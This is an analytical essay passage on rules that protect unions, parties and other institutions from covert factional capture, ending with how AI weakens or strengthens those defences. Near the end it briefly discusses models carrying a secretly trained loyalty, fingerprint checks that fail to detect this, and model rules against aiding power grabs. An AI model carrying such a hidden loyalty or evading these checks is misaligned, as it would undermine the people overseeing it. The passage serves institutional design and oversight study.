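After the 1961 court judgment, the electricians' new leaders moved vote counting out of head office. The Trotskyist journal International Socialism, which was critical of them, credits them with introducing a postal ballot run by the independent Electoral Reform Society and an appeals committee of ordinary members. Communists never regained control of the union. The new ballot probably helped keep them out, but the scandal had also ruined their reputation, and the union barred them from office a few years later.

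Most rules against capture are hard to judge because researchers usually have to infer from the order of events whether a rule change kept a faction out, although they can count votes and costs before and after the change.

### Postal ballots in British unions

The engineers' union voluntarily chose postal ballots in the early 1970s, by only 26 votes to 25 according to International Socialism. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1975), James Prior, a Conservative spokesman, said turnout was 8.6 per cent in the last election for general secretary before the change and 30.1 per cent in the latest one. Prior wanted the state to pay for such ballots, so he had a reason to pick a striking comparison. Still, by the earlier arithmetic, a rise of that size more than triples the bloc needed to overcome a mild lean.

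Right-wing candidates then beat the Broad Left, an open alliance that included Communists. International Socialism's *The AUEW defeat and after* (1975) blames the postal ballot and a hostile press campaign for much of the defeat. The rise in turnout was measured, but the losing side only inferred its effect on the result. The losers also complained that people who vote at home hear from newspapers instead of from each other. This is a real drawback, since members who discuss candidates in a branch meeting may learn which candidates work together.

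Conservative governments later made secret ballots compulsory. Darlington and Dobson (2015), in *The Conservative Government's Proposed Strike Ballot Thresholds*, trace the reasoning to a 1976 party document, which argued that militant minorities controlled unions whose members had to attend a branch meeting to vote. The Trade Union Act 1984 required secret ballots for leading posts and a register of members' names and addresses. Unions could still choose to vote in the workplace, and one MP complained in a debate recorded in Hansard that this made their leaders judges in their own court. Julian Lewis, who campaigned for postal voting, repeated a story about a union member who boasted of casting 129 votes in 1983, mostly on ballot papers found in waste-paper baskets. The Employment Act 1988 required unions to post voting papers to members' homes and introduced independent scrutiny.

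These laws made fraud harder but did not determine who won. Rogers reported in the Herald that the transport workers' leader, Ron Todd, abandoned an executive election over a security breach and asked the police to investigate. The union reran the vote by post, and the left slightly increased its majority, to 22 seats against 17.

The laws also failed to bring lasting high turnout. In August 2026 Unite (2026) counted 100,089 votes in its election for general secretary. It had sent out 970,945 ballot papers, according to The Spectator's *Unite members sit out leadership vote* (2026), so turnout was about 10 per cent. In Unite's executive elections that spring, turnout was 5.9 per cent and two organised slates won 59 of the 61 seats, as The Communist reported. UCU (2026), the union for university and college staff, recorded 8.5 per cent turnout in a postal election for vice-president. The engineers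 had similar turnout before they adopted postal ballots. The Unite slates campaigned openly, so this was not covert capture, but a hidden bloc would benefit just as much from turnout that low.

Ministers had also expected secret ballots to reveal a moderate majority that opposed strikes. Official figures reproduced by Darlington and Dobson show that 87 per cent of strike ballots between 2007 and 2014 supported action. Union leaders tend to call a ballot only when they expect to win, so the figures are an imperfect test of that view, but they offer little support for the idea that militants had been overriding other members. The TUC, the federation of British unions, says turnout in strike votes fell as soon as postal voting became compulsory, though it was arguing for other voting methods when it said this.

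A 2016 law required at least half of the members to vote before a strike could be lawful. Lyddon found in *Strike ballots under the 2016 Trade Union Act* that unions mostly responded by getting more people to vote, and that the threshold defeated only about half as many ballots as the government had predicted. This is some of the best evidence that a rule can raise participation. But a turnout threshold also gives opponents a reason not to vote. With 1,000 members, a vote of 495 to 4 would miss the threshold, even though a vote of 251 to 250 would meet it. If a union applied the same threshold to its own elections, a faction that expected to lose could void the result by abstaining.

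Postal ballots cost British unions roughly £10 million a year, according to estimates in the Department for Business and Trade's *Electronic and Workplace Balloting Phase 1 Secondary Legislation* (2026). The state helped to pay for them until 1996. The government now allows unions to hold ballots online, which is cheaper, but its analysts found no clear and consistent evidence that this will raise turnout.

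### Elections in American unions

The US Congress passed the Landrum-Griffin Act in 1959, after hearings on corruption in the Teamsters and other unions. The act requires regular elections, with a secret ballot for local officers. A union must mail every member notice of an election at least 15 days ahead, as the Labor Department explains in *Unions and Union Members*. Members can take a complaint to the department if the union's own procedures don't resolve it. The act also forbids anyone to spend union dues or an employer's money on promoting a candidate, according to the text in the Association for Union Democracy's *Title IV*.

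Petruska (2003), in *Choosing Competition*, collected evidence on whether leaders became easier to remove. The figures cover unions with more than 50,000 members:

| Period | Unions with at least one contested election | Unions where an incumbent lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 to 1966 | More than half | 10% |
| 1981 to 1998 | 65% | 22% |

The earlier period includes seven years after the Act passed, so this is not a proper before-and-after comparison. Another study cited by Petruska found that the share of national presidents who stayed in office rose in the Act's first six years. Incumbents kept large advantages. The Supreme Court let them give union jobs to their allies, and it upheld a union's ban on outside campaign money, which left challengers short of funds.

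A change in who votes may have mattered more. In 1989 the Teamsters settled a federal racketeering case by accepting government oversight and direct, secret elections in which members chose the national officers. Ron Carey, an outsider backed by a reform group, won the first election in 1991. Members of the car workers' union, where one caucus had held the presidency since the 1940s, also switched to direct elections after a corruption scandal and a settlement with the government. In 2023 Shawn Fain beat the incumbent president by 483 votes.

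An outsider won the first direct election in both unions, so direct elections may have helped challengers. But both unions also had federal monitors and a recent scandal, either of which could explain the result. Nor did the reform keep Teamsters elections close. Carey lost his post for breaking campaign finance rules, and in 2001 his successor, James P. Hoffa, outspent a challenger by ten to one and won about two-thirds of the vote.

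Petruska also recommends review boards of respected outsiders, which can hear members' complaints and overturn unfair elections. The car workers' union had such a board for decades, and Petruska praised the union's integrity. But two of its former presidents went to prison in the later scandal, so a board that mostly waits for complaints can miss serious wrongdoing.

### Who may join and who may vote

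In 2015 anyone could vote for the leader of the British Labour Party by paying £3 and declaring support for its values. When members of other parties signed up, officials began screening applicants, an effort nicknamed "Operation Ice Pick" after the weapon that killed Trotsky. Staff read applicants' social media posts and checked their names against those of other parties' candidates. According to the New Statesman, the people they barred included members of the Socialist Party, Militant's successor. Labour did not publish figures showing how many of the people it rejected were opponents and how many were sincere supporters.

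Jeremy Corbyn won with 59.5 per cent of the vote. Without the £3 supporters' votes, he would still have had about 51 per cent, so infiltrators among them can't have decided the result. Momentum, the group that grew out of his campaign, later banned outsiders from joining after MPs warned that it might be used for entryism.

In 2016 Labour let people who had joined in the previous six months vote for leader only if they paid a further £25 during a two-day window. The rule affected about 130,000 members. Five of them sued and won in the High Court, but lost on appeal. Corbyn was re-elected with a larger share of the vote. A waiting period like this can stop a sudden rush of opponents, but a patient faction can wait six months. Militant's early recruits spent that long on probation, and Jia Tan worked on XZ for 14 months before he could alter the code directly.

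British building societies, which are lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, adopted a better-targeted rule. Several had turned themselves into banks in the 1990s and given their members shares or cash, so people known as carpetbaggers opened accounts across the country hoping for another payout. From November 1997, Nationwide, the largest remaining society, made new members promise to give any windfall from their first five years to charity, and other societies adopted similar clauses. Anyone could still join and vote, but new members no longer had a personal reason to vote for a sale.

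The clause did not bind existing members, and in 1998 Nationwide's members voted against conversion by less than two percentage points. No society has converted since Bradford & Bingley in 2000. The clause probably contributed to this, although many societies also raised the minimum deposit for a new account. It cost honest savers almost nothing, but it deters only people who join for money, not a faction that wants control. The nearest equivalent for a charity or union is to make its posts less useful to a faction, for example by limiting how much a treasurer can spend alone.

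### Bans, oaths and secret societies

A ban on belonging to a rival organisation gives an institution legal grounds for removing people. Shaw (2015), in *Is Momentum a return to the bad old days*, argues that where Militant had embedded itself most deeply, notably in Liverpool, only expulsion could remove it. But the institution must first prove membership, and Communists had responded to Labour's ban by hiding theirs. Students for a Democratic Society dropped its exclusion clause, which left it with no agreed rule to use against Progressive Labor.

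The American Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 barred a union from using the National Labor Relations Board unless its officers swore that they were not Communists. The Board is the federal agency that runs recognition elections and hears complaints against employers, so a union whose officers refused couldn't appear on the ballot when a rival tried to take its members. In 1950 the Supreme Court upheld the part of the oath about party membership, but split evenly on the part about beliefs.

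Ben Gold, who led the fur workers' union, publicly resigned from the Communist Party that year and signed the oath. A jury later convicted him of swearing falsely, but the Supreme Court overturned the verdict because an FBI agent had contacted jurors. His case shows how hard it is to prove that someone has only pretended to leave. Communist-led unions declined in these years, but the CIO was expelling them at the same time, so the oath's effect can again only be inferred.

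The Landrum-Griffin Act replaced the oath with a criminal ban on Communists holding union office. The ban was meant to stop concealed control, but prosecutors used it against Archie Brown, a San Francisco docker who had never hidden his politics and whose fellow members had elected him anyway. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban by 5 votes to 4 as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial.

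Italy wrote a more careful law in January 1982, after the P2 scandal. It defines a secret association as a group that both hides its existence, aims or members and works to interfere with public bodies. That definition comes close to covert capture and excludes clubs that are merely private. Organisers face one to five years in prison, members face up to two, and public employees can lose their posts as well. The law also dissolved P2.

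Prosecutors have used the law only occasionally, and it can't help them find a group. Some Italian authorities went further than the law. The region of Marche made candidates for certain public posts declare that they were not Freemasons, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated freedom of association. Rules that require people to disclose a specific conflict of interest are easier to defend than rules that exclude every member of a lawful association.

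### Terms, thresholds and divided powers

Other defences require a faction to win more often or in more places. Nobody has measured their effect on factions, but one can calculate how many more votes or victories a faction needs to overcome some of them.

With staggered terms, only some of a board's seats come up for election each year. If a third do, a faction must win two annual elections to gain a majority, and if it has an even chance each year, it has only a one-in-four chance of winning twice in a row. The Southern Baptist conservatives faced about ten years of elections for this reason and won them all, so the rule delays a popular group without stopping it. It also protects a faction that has already won, because members who discover the faction must win two elections to vote it out.

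Requiring a supermajority for rule changes makes capture much harder than requiring a simple majority. Alongside 1,000 indifferent voters, a bloc of 63 wins a simple majority about 98 per cent of the time, but it would need about 595 members to win a two-thirds vote equally often. However, a supermajority also protects bad rules. If a faction already has rules it likes and 80 per cent of 1,000 other voters want to repair them, 201 faction members can block the repair under a two-thirds threshold, compared with about 600 under a simple majority. Supermajorities are therefore safest in an institution whose rules are already sound, so it makes sense to check the rules before entrenching them.

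Dividing the power of appointment addresses the weakness that Jadid exploited in Syria, where one bureau decided where every officer served. If one body draws up a shortlist and another chooses from it, a secret network needs people in both. A network with a one-in-ten chance of controlling each body would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of controlling both if the chances were independent, but they often aren't. In Turkey, the governing party's goodwill helped Gülen's followers in the police and the courts at the same time. Dividing the power also slows ordinary appointments and can leave posts empty.

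Two-person approval applies the same idea to single decisions. Lasse Collin let Jia Tan change XZ without anyone else's approval. If each change had needed a second person's approval, the attacker would have had to deceive that person too. But the project had hardly anyone else to ask, and the attacker, who already used sock puppets, might have used one as the second reviewer. The rule works only when somebody has checked that the two approvers are different people.

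### Which defences survive AI

AI most weakens rules that depend on the number of accounts or the passage of time, and does less damage to rules that require many real people to take part.

| Defence | Evidence before AI | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots with outside scrutiny | Turnout measured, effect on factions inferred | Invented voters make the membership register more important |
| Direct election of leaders | Inferred from two American unions | Persuasion becomes cheaper for every candidate |
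| Waiting periods | Exclusions counted, effect on factions unknown | Agents can keep false members active for months |
| Charity clauses | Inferred | Little |
| Bans and oaths | Inferred | Little, since proof of membership is still the difficulty |
| Staggered terms and supermajorities | Votes needed calculated, effect inferred | Little, if the voters are real |
| Two-person approval | Inferred | Both people may rely on the same AI system |

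Higher turnout and open debate still increase the number of votes a faction needs, as they did in 1961, whatever software it uses. AI might help raise turnout, since online voting lets organisers remind people who have not yet voted. But convenience alone may not bring in new voters. Darlington and Dobson point out that in Estonia, where people have been able to vote online since 2005, many of those who do so were already voting.

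Invented members are a more serious problem. A British union has some protection because its members pay subscriptions and usually have an employer who knows them. The Department for Business and Trade's *Code of Practice on Electronic and Workplace Balloting* (2026) adds rules for online votes. An independent scrutineer with a current security certificate must run the vote, and nobody standing in the election should choose the voting method. Unions must consider the security risk, and the code mentions interference by foreign states and hackers. These measures protect the system from intruders but do less about false names already on the register, so a scrutineer's power to inspect it is important.

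Online projects rarely know who their members are. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for such cases. A trusted issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has no credential yet. The person can then prove to a website that they hold one without revealing their name. The site sees the same pseudonym on every visit, so nobody can open two accounts there with one credential. Other sites see different pseudonyms, so they can't compare them to track anybody. The company World offers a version based on iris scans, which regulators in several countries, including Spain, have ordered it to stop collecting over privacy concerns.

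Under such a scheme, one person with 200 accounts would have to recruit 200 people. Involving them would bring back much of the old risk of exposure, although someone who rents out a credential need not know what it is for. North Korea's remote workers have found plenty of people willing to rent out an identity. A credential also can't show whether its holder votes independently, so 63 real people who vote as a bloc would all pass. The issuer would also be worth capturing, since it could invent voters or refuse to recognise real ones. For a small association, meeting each new member in person once may work as well and cost less.

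### Software that examines rules and records

Forethought's "charter tech" would find loopholes and suggest safer wording that keeps the drafters' intention. A second program would read an organisation's documents in the background and raise an alert when somebody proposed a risky change. Forethought suggests testing these tools first with groups that change their rules often, such as open-source projects, so that developers can compare the tools' predictions with what happens.

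This would probably have helped the Southern Baptist moderates, who learned what the bylaws allowed only after their opponents had begun to use them. But a faction could exploit a loophole before members can close it, so it makes sense to use the software before adopting a constitution. An institution could also let an outside board suspend a newly discovered loophole until members can vote on closing it, but then a faction would want seats on that board.

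Forethought also proposes "structured transparency", which concerns what officials do rather than what the rules allow. An institution would deposit its records in a secure system controlled by an oversight body. AI would compare them with the institution's public statements, look for decisions that broke normal procedure, and report any irregularities without releasing the underlying files. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of a faulty computer system. In the electricians' union, a check like this might have flagged that nearly all the disqualified branches had voted for the same candidate.

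The simpler version only helps existing auditors read more, and Forethought thinks current AI can do this with decent reliability. It is much less confident that the AI would be reliable when institutions tamper with the records they deposit, as a faction in control would. False alarms could also ruin the reputation of a department with an ordinary number of mistakes, so Forethought wants people to have a right of reply. It suggests testing the tools on old cases whose documents are now public, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, so that institutions know the error rate before anyone's career depends on the results.

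Where an institution lets AI rank staff or mark examinations, somebody has to protect the system from tampering. Forethought recommends that AI companies give different stages of development to different teams, have several people review all the code, and let outside auditors examine the training data. It also recommends that they record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and check it regularly. A changed fingerprint shows that somebody has altered the model, but an unchanged one doesn't rule out a loyalty trained into the model earlier. Forethought advises governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These were proposals in 2025, not descriptions of company practice, and Forethought concedes that many of them would slow work down. A ministry could still adopt a modest version by requiring two officials from different departments to approve any change to its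 ranking system.

### The rules AI companies give their models

Some developers now tell their models not to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its armed forces or its economy. It compares the model to the soldiers and officials who have stopped such attempts by refusing to take part. In smaller cases, the model should use judgement and consider whether people are gaining power fairly and openly, and whether anyone can hold them to account. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, rules out using the company's models to erode participation in civic processes.

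Capturing a union branch or a housing association falls far below the threshold for Anthropic's absolute limit. Anthropic's questions about fairness and openness fit covert capture well, but a model can apply them only if it knows what is happening.

PowerBench and Hall's test of authoritarian projects found that models differ widely in how often they refuse to help with a grab for power. Both tests used plain requests, so they show little about whether a model would notice a plan spread over months of ordinary work.

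Forethought wants companies to review their logs, and wants models to alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. The intrusion may be worth it to prevent a coup. In a party or a union, similar alerts would flag many honest caucuses, and the people who received them might belong to the faction trying to take over.
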